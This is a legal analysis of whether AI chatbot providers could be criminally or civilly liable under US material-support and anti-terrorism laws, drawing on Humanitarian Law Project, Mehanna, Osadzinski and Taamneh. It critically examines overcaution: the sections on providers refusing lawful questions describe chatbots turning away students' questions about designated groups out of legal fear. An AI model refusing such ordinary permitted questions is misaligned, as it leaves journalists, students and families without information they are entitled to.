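If a user is acting for a designated group, a model's answer looks like a service to the group, even though no employee of the provider has seen it. The user requests and receives the answer, so it is unlike independent advocacy. Nobody at the provider normally reads a prompt before the model answers it, so it would be odd to say that the company coordinates with the user in the everyday sense, which involves people who are aware of each other. But the U.S. Supreme Court also used the phrase "at the direction of", and a model does what its user asks.

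The plaintiffs asked the justices how much contact counts as coordination. They wanted to know whether any communication with any member would be enough or whether it had to be with a leader, and whether a relationship through an intermediary would count. The majority called these questions "entirely hypothetical" and left them for a later case with definite facts.

A provider could easily supply those facts. If an ISWAP fighter asks about his own toothache, the model has helped a member, and arguably not the organisation. The AI units that Antonia Juelich's interviewees described are a much clearer case of helping the organisation, because they put questions to chatbots on behalf of the chain of command. If a group uses an app that another company built on the provider's model, that company is also an intermediary.

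The absence of a knowing employee matters more to the mental element of the offence. In upholding the statute, Roberts described it as covering speech to groups "that the speaker knows to be terrorist organizations". Fertig knew whom he wanted to teach, but a chatbot provider may have only a stored conversation in which a user mentions that he runs fuel supplies for ISWAP. The model used that statement to produce its answer, and an automated filter may have flagged it, but no person read it.

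A prosecutor could argue that a company should not escape liability by giving software a job that an employee used to do. If a consultant had received the same message and then planned the fuel deliveries, nobody would doubt that he knew. The provider would respond that § 2339B only covers support given knowingly, that a stored file is not knowledge, and that it cannot read millions of conversations a day. The provider should usually win on the statute's wording, unless it stopped reviewing flagged conversations because it expected to find groups like ISWAP in them, which could be wilful blindness. The defence also largely fails once a responsible employee reads the conversation and believes it.

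### Translation, bookkeeping and other harmless help

The majority's reasoning makes it hard to argue in defence that the help was harmless. The Court let Congress ban even lessons in peaceful negotiation, which are about as benign as support for a designated group can be. If a provider knows that a customer is the PKK and keeps translating its letters to aid agencies, the translation is work done for the group at its request, and the content of the letters would not matter. A historian who translates the same letters for a book, without any contact with the PKK, acts independently and commits no offence.

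The argument about legitimacy is weak in cases like this. A human rights organisation lends a group some of its good name by working with it openly, but a chatbot subscription does not improve the PKK's reputation. The argument about freed resources fits much better, because a group that uses a model to do its accounts can stop paying a bookkeeper or give him other work.

Even Breyer's approach would help a provider only in some cases. He named computer programming among the services that could free funds for terrorism, and he cited testimony to Congress about an accountant whose advice helps conceal terrorist money. Programming and bookkeeping are among the most common uses of a model. His narrower reading would protect a provider whose model explained human rights law, or perhaps edited a political speech, if nobody at the company knew this was likely to assist violence.

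### Does the First Amendment cover output?

All nine justices in *Humanitarian Law Project* treated the plaintiffs' lessons as speech. A model's text is less obviously speech, because the model has no rights of its own and no employee of the provider chose the words.

A federal court in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her teenage son killed himself. He had been chatting with a bot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death. The company sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds, comparing its bots to computer-controlled characters in video games. Senior District Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights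 for AI Chatbot* (2025).

"Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," Conway wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system behind a chatbot.) In her view, the company had listed other media that the First Amendment protects without explaining how its chatbots resembled them. She wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025), which left the company free to try again with better arguments. Some accounts overstate the order by reporting that she found the output not to be speech.

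The First Amendment protects people who want to read or hear something as well as those who say it, so the source of the words may not matter. Character Technologies also argued that a victory for the mother would violate its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, partly because she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change the product, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but let the case go ahead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that other courts have been less enthusiastic about this right and finds the order's treatment of free speech strange.

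FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties then settled before a higher court ruled, so another trial judge could disagree with the order.

The argument has since come up in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October 2026 the widow of a man killed at Florida State University opposed OpenAI's First Amendment defence in federal court. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, maintains that output is speech and not conduct. His practical argument is that otherwise the government could decide what AI may say. This concern is serious, because a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise it if output had no protection at all.

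A provider that knowingly served a designated group would gain little from winning this argument. Its output would have the same protection as Fertig's lessons, which the Court allowed Congress to ban. The users' right to receive information would not help much either, because the user would be the group itself, and the law's purpose is to keep specialised help from it.

The First Amendment would matter much more if the government tried to control what models tell everyone. If Congress required chatbots to refuse all questions about the PKK's tactics, for example, the people most affected would be journalists, students and Kurdish families, who have their own claim to the answers. *Humanitarian Law Project* would not support such a rule, because it upheld a ban on helping particular organisations that did not cover independent speech.

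### Whether providers would refuse lawful questions

Companies can also restrict lawful speech without any order from Congress, because they fear prosecution. Douek argues that social media platforms have done this for years. Her clearest example is Zoom, which cancelled several events featuring Leila Khaled, an activist associated with the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a designated group. Zoom's representatives said that the law was "not horribly clear" and that they did not know whether hosting her would count as providing a service. Zoom cancelled the events even though its representatives thought a court would have to read the law very aggressively to find the company liable.

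Douek finds a similar pattern on platforms that advertise light moderation. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, tells users that the law requires it to exclude content posted by or on behalf of terrorist organisations. Rumble, a video site popular with people banned from other platforms, prohibits material that supports groups on the US or Canadian lists. Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation here than at Facebook, because these companies attract users by promising not to censor them.

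Large platforms have removed a great deal of lawful material in the process. YouTube's automated tool for finding terrorist propaganda deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting human rights abuses in places such as Syria. In 2021 Facebook removed references to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, because its systems confused the name with a designated group's. A review that Meta commissioned found unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users and attributed it partly to how Meta interpreted its duties under the material-support laws.

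More recently, 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, counted at least 3,520 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which Meta restricted content about Palestinian struggles. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) gives the example of a Palestinian radio station's post reporting that Hamas's military wing had claimed responsibility for shelling Israeli towns. The count suggests that the problem has continued, but it does not show how many of the restrictions were related to US law.

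Douek acknowledges that platforms have other reasons to remove such material: advertisers dislike it, most users do not want to see it, and politicians complain about it. There is good evidence that the law itself had an effect on Zoom and on the platforms that cite the law, but the evidence for YouTube is thinner. Douek had seen no public sign that the government planned to prosecute a platform. But Robert Chesney (2012), in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, had already warned that "the mere prospect of prosecution" could matter even though the ruling was limited.

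AI providers have similar reasons for caution. They face equally unclear law and the same penalties, and they also rely on automated filters. Refusing a request takes very little effort and attracts less attention than deleting a video. When YouTube removes a film, the person who uploaded it can complain publicly, but a student whose question about Hamas goes unanswered will probably rephrase it or try another chatbot.

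However, refusing questions on a subject does little to protect a provider under § 2339B, because liability depends on who the user is. A provider that refuses questions about Hamas's history would turn away many students and still face the same risk from a Hamas bookkeeper who asks only about spreadsheets. Refusals also annoy paying customers, who can easily switch to a competitor. It would make more sense for a provider to investigate suspicious accounts and close those it can link to a designated group.

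Platforms faced a similar choice, and many still removed lawful discussion of designated groups, because software can recognise a group's name far more easily than its members. AI providers will probably do some of this too, particularly after a prosecution or a well-publicised attack. They might also block whole regions where a designated group is powerful. That would reduce the legal risk more than refusing to discuss particular subjects, but in northern Yemen, for example, it would cut off doctors and schoolchildren along with the Houthis.

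## Prosecutions over websites, translations and software

The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* asked in advance whether their plans were lawful. In three criminal cases, juries had to judge informational or technical help that the defendant had already given or tried to give. Sami Al-Hussayen ran websites, Tarek Mehanna translated propaganda and Thomas Osadzinski wrote a computer script. No defendant sold a product to the public, so their cases are only partly comparable to an AI provider's.

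### Al-Hussayen's websites

Al-Hussayen was a Saudi doctoral student in computer science at the University of Idaho. FBI agents arrested him in February 2003, after reading about 20,000 of his emails and monitoring about 9,000 of his phone calls. Williams (2008) writes in *Prosecuting Website Development Under the Material Support to Terrorism Statutes* that the government had never before used these laws against someone who had done little more than run websites.

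The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Charged with Conspiracy to Provide Material Support to Hamas* (2004) alleged that a Saudi man operated more than a dozen websites belonging to two Islamic charities, a Saudi company and two radical Saudi clerics, and that he moderated an email group for people interested in violent jihad, which grew to more than 2,400 members. Some of the websites carried videos meant to recruit fighters, and two linked to the official website of Hamas, a designated group, where visitors could donate.

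Prosecutors brought one charge under § 2339B, alleging that he conspired to give Hamas money and communications equipment. They brought two more under § 2339A, which applies even if the support doesn't go to a designated terrorist group. Those charges alleged that he knew and intended that his computer skills would help recruit fighters and raise funds for violence in Israel, Chechnya and elsewhere. His lawyers conceded most of the facts but argued that the First Amendment protected what he had done. They also questioned whether he had read what he uploaded. On one site, he had posted 74 of the 3,579 messages, according to FindLaw's *Is Being a Webmaster for Controversial Islamic Websites a Crime*.

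The trial took place six years before *Humanitarian Law Project*, so the judge had no Supreme Court test of coordination to give the jury. He proposed telling jurors instead that the law protects speech unless it causes imminent harm. Prosecutors objected that they had not set out to prove such harm, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Role of the First Amendment?*. The jury apparently received a similar instruction. Russell reported in *Al-Hussayen acquitted in terror case* that one juror, John Steger, said he was surprised to learn that people could say whatever they wanted if it would not cause imminent action.

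In June 2004, after a seven-week trial, the jury acquitted Al-Hussayen of all three terrorism charges. Steger attributed the acquittals to a lack of evidence. He thought 95% of the material was fine and that Al-Hussayen had a right to post the rest. "There was not a word spoken that indicated he supported terrorism," he said later (UPI, 2004). The foreman was less sure that the terrorism charges had been the easy ones to decide. The local US attorney, Tom Moss, maintained that the case was about Al-Hussayen's conduct in providing expert services for recruiting and fundraising.

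Williams infers that the jurors expected harder evidence, such as weapons or a hiding place. He thinks the statutes were poorly suited to websites because they never mentioned the internet, and he proposes a separate offence requiring specific intent to help terrorists.

Williams's argument about the wording is weaker now, because Congress added "service" to the definition of material support a few months after the acquittal and prosecutors have since won convictions for online work. But Al-Hussayen's thin connection to Hamas would still be a problem for prosecutors. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, someone who links to a group's donation page without dealing with the group has probably acted independently.

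### Mehanna's translations

Mehanna, an American from the Boston suburbs, flew to Yemen in 2004 to look for a terrorist training camp but found none and came home. The next year he began translating Arabic material, some of it produced by al-Qaeda, for At-Tibyan, a website for the group's sympathisers. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Mehanna* (2013), prosecutors treated the trip as an attempt to provide material support, with himself as the recruit, and the translations as material support in the form of a service.

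Mehanna gave the translations to the website, not to al-Qaeda. *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)*, from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which backed his appeal, states that the government never showed he had any contact with the group. But he knew that al-Qaeda was a terrorist organisation, and the government said he also knew it had requested some of the work. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes a private message in which an At-Tibyan administrator told him that al-Qaeda wanted a video of one of its leaders translated. Mehanna later suggested improvements to the video. The administrator also sent him an unreleased al-Qaeda video, which he translated, and told him not to show it to anyone before its release.

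The judge told the jury that a person who acts entirely independently of a terrorist group is not guilty, even if he advances its goals. To convict, jurors had to find that Mehanna acted in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. His lawyers asked the judge to add that a conviction required a "direct connection" to the group. The judge refused, and the First Circuit agreed that neither the statute nor *Humanitarian Law Project* requires one.

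The jury convicted him on every count, and he was sentenced to seventeen and a half years. The First Circuit affirmed in November 2013 because the evidence about Yemen was enough on its own. When prosecutors offer a jury two theories and the evidence supports one, an appeals court can uphold the verdict without examining the other. The court therefore never decided whether the translations alone would have been a crime, and people who cite the case as deciding this are mistaken. It did approve the judge's instructions on coordination, which a commentary on Lawfare describes as useful guidance.

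Many groups would reach an AI model through an app that another company built. Because the First Circuit rejected a direct-link requirement, that intermediary would not by itself protect the model's provider. But Mehanna allegedly knew who had asked for the work, while a provider that sees only a developer's access key usually does not know who is making a request.

Coordination is still difficult to explain to a jury. In 2019 the First Circuit vacated another defendant's conviction for conspiring to support ISIS because the trial judge had defined "coordination" wrongly, according to Justia's *United States v. Wright* (2019).

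### Osadzinski's script

Thomas Osadzinski was a computer science student in Chicago who admired ISIS. Many of the group's videos were on the messaging platform Telegram, but platforms kept deleting such material. He wrote a script that automatically copied, organised and redistributed the videos. According to the Department of Justice complaint against him, supporters previously had to do this by hand, which could take a long time. By October 2019, one channel he had made with the script held more than 17,000 files.

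Osadzinski shared the script with people he took to be ISIS supporters and spent hours teaching two of them to use it. They were undercover FBI agents, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Osadzinski* (2024). Prosecutors therefore charged him with attempting to provide services to ISIS, an offence that does not require that any help reach the group. He plainly knew what ISIS did, since he had sent one agent a video that ended with a montage of beheadings and remarked that "the end is the best".

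The judge told the jury that "services" means concerted activity and that the statute does not forbid independent activity or advocacy. At Osadzinski's request, the judge repeated the point about advocacy in a separate instruction. The jury convicted Osadzinski, and he received seven and a half years in prison, below the 20 years the sentencing guidelines advised.

On appeal he argued that he had only expressed himself independently. The Seventh Circuit assumed that everything he did was speech, including writing code, because the government did not dispute it. But the court had "no difficulty" finding that he had provided a service. It held that he gave expert advice or assistance by using technical training to write and run the script and then teaching others to use it. Software can therefore be a service to a designated group, and a defendant cannot avoid liability just by showing that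 code is speech.

The court's reasoning on coordination is less straightforward. The evidence included an ISIS propaganda film, *Inside 8*, which urged supporters to open new accounts whenever platforms closed old ones. If a public appeal like this counted as direction, anyone who watched the film and then shared ISIS videos might be guilty. The judges rejected that result and pointed to Osadzinski's other conduct. He had subtitled and narrated ISIS videos, offered technical help to "brothers" and agreed to show an agent how the script worked so that the agent could pass the instructions to ISIS members. He had also suggested that the group's media offices give him access to their channels so he could organise them.

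That is good evidence of an attempt to work with ISIS, but the Seventh Circuit did not say how much of it was necessary, and acknowledged that later cases would have to draw the line. One of them may be that of Akayed Ullah, who detonated a bomb in a New York subway station and said he had done it "on behalf of the Islamic State". Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026) write that the Second Circuit's April ruling in his case limited an important counterterrorism charge.

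Prosecutors have also won convictions in other cases over ISIS media. The Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Convicted of Conspiring to Provide Material Support to ISIS* concerns Ashraf Al Safoo, a leader of an online organisation that made propaganda at ISIS's direction. In July 2026 Anas Said of Houston pleaded guilty to concealing material support, according to the IRS's *ISIS supporter admits to disseminating terrorist propaganda via social media* (2026). He had made clips and sent one to an ISIS-linked outlet, which agreed to publish it. Neither announcement mentions AI, and US courts do not seem to have ruled yet on a defendant who supplied AI to a designated group or used it on the group's behalf. Someone who subtitled ISIS videos with a chatbot would probably be convicted, as Osadzinski was, because the group would receive the same help.

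### How the script differs from a general-purpose model

A historian or journalist might also want a script that copies Telegram channels. Osadzinski was prosecuted because of what he wanted his script to achieve and whom he gave it to. He told an agent that he was building an archive nobody could take down, and he hoped the volume of copies would distract Western intelligence agencies while ISIS supporters planned attacks. He shared the script with people he believed supported ISIS, along with a manual he had written on organising the group's material.

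A general-purpose model has no such purpose or audience. If a chatbot wrote the same script for an ISIS supporter, the provider would have supplied working code to someone it knew nothing about, through a product that millions of others use for homework and spreadsheets. Nothing in *Osadzinski* suggests that this would be a crime.

But Osadzinski's aims mattered because they helped prove coordination and because an attempt requires specific intent. If a provider actually serves a group that it knows to be ISIS, prosecutors can charge the completed offence, and the lack of such aims would not protect the company.

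Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on AI and criminal liability, compares two companies whose customers broke the law. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to hide their purpose and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Juries convicted three of its officers, and two more pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, according to its indictment, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial.

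Just Security takes three questions from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. A chatbot resembles Backpage on the first question, because its answers fit each user's circumstances. It is much more like FedEx on the other two. The detail is weaker evidence of intent than it was at Backpage, because it comes from the user's request, not an employee's decision to help. But both prosecutions depended on whether the company meant to further the crime, so the comparison is less useful under § 2339B.

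### Who provides an automated answer?

Osadzinski's script ran automatically once he started it, but the copying was still his work because he had written the script and chosen what to copy. With a hosted chatbot, the company builds and runs the model while the user decides what it does, so it is less clear who has "provided" the result.

A prosecutor could treat the release of the model, the opening of an account or the generation of each answer as the act of support. The choice matters because the company must have the necessary knowledge while it is providing the support. Release is the weakest basis for a charge, because a company releasing a model has no particular recipient in mind, and releasing a hosted model gives users nothing until they log in.

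An account is different because it gives a particular person access, and that access continues after the company learns who the person is. Each answer the AI gives is closer to what the statute calls expert advice, and the conversation may reveal who is asking, but answering is also the step in which no employee takes part.

Prosecutors could rely on more than one of these. In Osadzinski's case they described the services as a combination of the code, the Telegram channels, the distribution and his efforts to divert the police. Against an AI company, the simplest charge would probably be providing continued access to the account, since it avoids any argument about who composed the answers. The answers would still be useful evidence of how the group benefited and what the company had learned.

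The first argument for treating the answers as the company's own service is that the company controls them. It trained the model, runs it on computers that it owns or rents, charges for access and can block answers. Customers are also used to receiving services from machines. When a cash machine pays out, the bank has served the customer even though no employee took part. On this view, a provider that sells instant expert help cannot claim that somebody else supplied it.

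The opposing argument is that the user operates the model, much as an accountant operates a spreadsheet. The user chooses the task, supplies the facts and decides what to do with the result. The company often cannot predict what the model will write, and Just Security suggests that this may protect developers from liability for offences that require knowledge. It also describes a fatal self-driving car crash in Tempe, Arizona, where prosecutors declined to charge the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

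The crash is an imperfect comparison because the car did something its makers had tried to prevent, whereas a chatbot that helps a fighter fix a generator is working as designed. The company may not have predicted the exact words, but it expected the model to answer questions about generators.

Calling the model a tool also may not protect the provider, because giving a tool to a designated group can be material support too. The argument is more useful under § 2339A, because a company that rents out a tool will rarely know what crime a customer is planning.

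A company that hosts a model is better seen as providing the answers as a service, because it takes part in producing each one. This is even more true of an agent that books transport for the user over an afternoon. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer is much more like a tool, because the company has no part in what happens after the download.

### When the model seems to recognise the user

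A model's output sometimes suggests that it has identified the user's purpose. For example, a man might never name his group but mention a camp near Lake Chad, a commander and a shortage of drone batteries. Before giving him a charging schedule, the model writes in its reasoning that he probably belongs to ISWAP, the Boko Haram faction. A prosecutor would want to argue that the company knew this, even though no employee saw the reasoning.

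The argument that software has taken over an employee's job is stronger here than when a revealing message is only stored, because the company's system drew the conclusion and then helped the man anyway. It would be stronger still if a memory feature recorded "handles supplies for ISWAP" and used the note to tailor later answers, because the company would be using the information to improve its product while denying that it had the information.

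The provider can reasonably reply that a model is not an employee or an officer, and that "knowingly" describes a defendant's state of mind. The model's sentence about ISWAP is also only a guess. A model might write the same thing about a novelist trying out a character or a researcher testing its safeguards, so a company that believed every such sentence would accuse many innocent people.

Attribution would also create the most liability for the companies whose models were best at spotting terrorists. This would give companies an incentive to train their models not to write that a user might be a terrorist. If they did, safety teams would lose some of the records that help them find dangerous accounts.

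A court would therefore probably not treat the model's guess alone as the company's knowledge. The written record would still matter as evidence, especially if a reviewer had read it or managers had deliberately kept anyone from seeing it.

Refusals can also leave an awkward record. Suppose the model refuses to help the same man plan an ambush, noting that he seems to belong to ISWAP, and then answers his next question about batteries. The safeguard sorted his requests by apparent danger, but § 2339B covers help with ISWAP's batteries as well as its ambushes.

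## Twitter v. Taamneh and civil suits by victims

Victims of an attack can sue a provider under § 2333(d) for aiding and abetting it, even if prosecutors never charge the provider. The leading decision on such suits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), in which three social media companies defeated a suit over a massacre in Istanbul. An AI provider would rely on the decision heavily, but the Court's reasoning applies less well to a chatbot than to Twitter.

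### The Reina attack and the lawsuit

Early on 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov fired more than 120 rounds into a crowd of over 700 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, killing 39 and injuring 69. ISIS had ordered him to Turkey to carry out an attack, and he had planned it with one of the group's emirs.

Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. It said the companies knew this but did not remove enough of the accounts and videos, and that their recommendation algorithms matched ISIS material with the users most likely to be interested in it. It also alleged that Google had approved some ISIS videos for advertising and shared the revenue with the people who posted them.

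The complaint did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the Reina attack, or that Masharipov had ever used them. A trial judge dismissed the case, the Ninth Circuit revived it, and the Supreme Court reversed in May 2023. There had been no trial, so the justices took the allegations as true and asked only whether they described aiding and abetting.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

When Congress amended the statute, it did not define "aids and abets" but told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Bernard Welch had no job, left the house most evenings and came back with antiques and jewellery, some of which he melted down in a furnace in the garage. Linda Hamilton, who lived with him, kept the books for his sales of these goods, took customers' cheques in her own name and falsified her tax returns at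 his direction.

After five years of this, Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Hamilton was not there and apparently knew nothing about the killing, but the court held her liable. She knew that Welch was committing some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk of that.

The D.C. Circuit set out three elements. The person the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The defendant must be generally aware, when giving the help, of playing a role in illegal or wrongful activity. The defendant must also "knowingly and substantially" assist the wrongful act itself. Courts look at six factors to decide whether the help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

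Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Taamneh* opinion for all nine justices, warned against using these factors as a rigid checklist. Their purpose, he wrote, is to identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Without such a limit, merchants would be liable for whatever their customers did with their goods, and a company that transmits emails would be liable for their contents.

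Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together on a sliding scale. If the help was slight, the plaintiff needs strong evidence that the defendant knew about the wrongdoing, but a court can more easily infer a guilty mind if the help was direct and extraordinary.

The defendant must have aided the attack that injured the plaintiff, so general support for a terrorist group is not enough. But the defendant need not have known every detail of the attack. Thomas gave the example of someone who helps others break into a building at night and is liable when their torches accidentally burn it down. The more remote the help is from the attack, the more a court should demand proof that the help was intentional and substantially furthered the attack. A plaintiff who cannot connect the help to a particular attack must prove that it was so pervasive that it assisted all of the group's attacks, as Hamilton's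 bookkeeping assisted every burglary.

### Why the platforms won

Alassaf's family had met the first two elements of the test. ISIS had committed a wrong, and the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. The claim failed on the third element, mainly because the family faulted the companies for not acting. The companies had built platforms that anyone could use and set up algorithms to sort the content, and after that they "at most allegedly stood back and watched".

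In the Court's view, building a platform is no more blameworthy than building a telephone network, and people don't normally say that a phone company abets drug deals arranged by phone. The companies had the same "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" relationship with ISIS as with their more than one billion other users. The family had identified no legal duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for crime. Because nothing tied the platforms to the Reina attack in particular, the family's theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack.

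The claim that Google shared advertising revenue failed for lack of detail. The complaint included no figure, so the Court could not rule out that Google had approved only one video and shared only $50.

The Ninth Circuit had focused on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. Thomas called this a mistake, because the six factors are meant to show whether a defendant culpably associated itself with the wrongdoing. A plaintiff who proves that a designated group found a chatbot extremely useful would therefore still have to prove the main issue, the provider's culpability.

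Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* accepts that the result may be right but objects to the Court calling the companies' help passive. The objection has some force, because a company that designs a system to choose each viewer's next video has done more than fail to act, even if it never singled out ISIS.

### What the Court left open

Thomas listed several situations in which a supplier might still be liable, including where the "provider of routine services does so in an unusual way". He cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler mailed a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use. An AI company might fall into this category if it learned that a customer was a front for a designated group and then switched off safeguards or trained a special version of its model for that customer.

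A supplier might also be liable if it provides "such dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group would aid a foreseeable attack. A general chatbot probably doesn't fit that description, since most people use it for tasks like homework and emails. A model that a company had trained to design explosives would come much closer. Plaintiffs might also cite a provider's own safety tests if these found that its model could give serious help with weapons.

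The Court also suggested that a platform could be liable if it "consciously and selectively" promoted a terrorist group's content. It did not rule out that some companies have a legal duty to remove dangerous users, but said that even such a duty would not have made the platforms' distant inaction abetting.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to call it narrow. She noted that the Court had no factual record and had relied on how these complaints described the platforms and algorithms, so other allegations might lead to other results. A plaintiff suing an AI provider would quote her concurrence early, because the *Taamneh* plaintiffs did not allege that a company's product had written anything for ISIS.

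### Direct liability under § 2333(a)

Victims can also sue under an older provision, § 2333(a), by arguing that a company itself committed an act of international terrorism when it gave terrorists material support. This may appeal to victims of an attacker with no ties to a designated group, because only aiding-and-abetting claims require that such a group was involved in the attack.

The definition of international terrorism makes the argument difficult. The provider's own conduct must break the criminal law, be violent or dangerous, and appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. If a provider knowingly sells a designated group a subscription that the group uses for its payroll, the provider may have committed a serious federal crime under § 2339B, but the sale is not violent and appears intended only to make money.

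In *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation* (2008), the Seventh Circuit held that knowingly donating to Hamas could itself be an act of international terrorism, and compared it to giving a loaded gun to a child. In *Linde v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Second Circuit threw out a verdict against a Jordanian bank because the trial judge had told jurors that a breach of § 2339B was automatically an act of international terrorism. The jury should have decided whether the bank's services also met the other parts of the definition.

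For a chatbot, the answer would depend on what the model did and what the company knew. Knowingly helping a designated group improve a bomb is plausibly dangerous to human life. But if nobody at the company saw the request, it would be hard to say that the company appeared to intend to intimidate anyone.

Courts also disagree about how directly the company's own act must have caused the injury, particularly when the money or goods went through a government that had other uses for them. Alassaf's family also brought direct claims, but lost them in the trial court and did not appeal. In most suits against an AI provider, aiding-and-abetting claims are more promising than direct claims.

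### Drug companies in Iraq and banks in Afghanistan

Since *Taamneh*, two appeals courts have reached different results in suits against companies that did business with people linked to terrorists. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit revived a case against 21 companies from five corporate families, including AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Must Face Claims They Aided Iraqi Terrorist Group* (2026). The plaintiffs are Americans injured in Iraq by Jaysh al-Mahdi, a Shia militia, and relatives of people it injured or killed.

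Judge Pillard (2026) set out the bribery allegations in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*. The militia controlled Iraq's health ministry, and the companies allegedly paid it cash "commissions", typically 20% of a contract's price, and delivered extra batches of free drugs that it could sell on the black market. The companies' agents signed contracts at the ministry's headquarters, where they walked past armed fighters and "Death to America" slogans. Some US personnel called the militia "The Pill Army" because it sometimes paid its men in medicine.

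No document links a particular bribe to a particular bomb, and the D.C. Circuit did not require one, because money is interchangeable and the suit covers a limited set of attacks, in the same country and years as the payments. The court thought this connection somewhat indirect, so it looked for stronger evidence of culpability and found it in the bribery. Twitter had treated ISIS like any other user, whereas the drug companies had "bespoke dealings" with the militia. The ruling only lets the case continue, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

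The companies describe the same events very differently. AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which the defendants filed jointly in August to request Supreme Court review, says they supplied cancer drugs and baby heart monitors to a ministry that the United States was also funding. They say free goods and commissions were standard in the ministry's large contracts, and warn that the ruling will discourage businesses and charities from working in troubled countries.

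The designated group in the lawsuit was Hezbollah, not Jaysh al-Mahdi. The plaintiffs say Hezbollah planned and authorised the attacks. An AI provider that helped an undesignated militia could therefore face the same kind of suit if a designated group had planned and authorised the militia's attacks.

The Second Circuit, in New York, had taken a stricter approach six months earlier. In *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), Americans injured in attacks in Afghanistan and relatives of victims sued Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered and Danske Bank. The court upheld the dismissal. It wrote that the banks may have been indifferent or even negligent, but "indifference is not enough" (quoted in JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks*, 2025). Freshfields' *Theories of Liability Under the Anti-Terrorism Act Continue to Evolve* explains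 that the court required a "concrete nexus" between the bank's conduct and a terrorist attack. Trial courts in New York have followed the decision, including in a March 2026 ruling for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The drug companies tell the Supreme Court that the two decisions conflict. They say the Second Circuit rejected the argument that money is interchangeable and looked for an intent to further terrorism, even where the banks had allegedly helped launder money. The facts of the cases differ, because the drug companies allegedly paid the militia itself. But the courts also seem to disagree about what "knowingly" requires.

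Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a defendant must at least know that its help will be used for further acts of terrorism or will make them materially more likely, but it need not want the attacks to happen. Judge Pillard relied on the word "knowingly" in the statute and on a long line of cases that require less proof of intent in civil suits than in prosecutions. The companies reply that *Taamneh* describes an abettor as someone who participates in a wrong "as something that he wishes to bring about", and requires "intentional aid" when the link to an attack is weak.

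The D.C. Circuit's reading fits the statute better, since Congress could easily have required intent. *Taamneh* is harder to interpret because Thomas took much of his language about intent from criminal cases but expressly declined to decide how far the criminal and civil rules differ. The government's position does not settle the matter either. Its lawyer told the justices during the *Taamneh* argument that the drug companies had allegedly bent the rules, but the government later said that the foreseeability of an attack alone does not establish the necessary connection.

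Even the D.C. Circuit requires more for civil liability than § 2339B requires for a conviction, where knowingly serving a designated group is enough. A company that knowingly kept ISWAP's payroll running could therefore be guilty of a crime and still win the civil case, unless the plaintiffs showed that it also knew the work would support attacks.

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Atchley* in April. Unless the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, plaintiffs have good reason to sue in Washington. The companies say the statute's broad rules on where to file make that easy.

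The range of plaintiffs may also grow. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) describes *Golden Adventure*, one of the first aiding-and-abetting suits of this kind against Chinese companies. Its claims rest entirely on damage to an American's business and property. If those claims succeed, a provider could be sued by the owner of a wrecked ship or factory even if nobody was hurt.

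### Gun makers and an internet provider

The Supreme Court has since favoured suppliers in cases outside terrorism law. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of abetting dealers who sold weapons to traffickers for the cartels. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. The manufacturers knew that some dealers broke the law, but they sold guns through ordinary distribution channels, and Mexico mostly accused them of not policing the dealers strictly enough.

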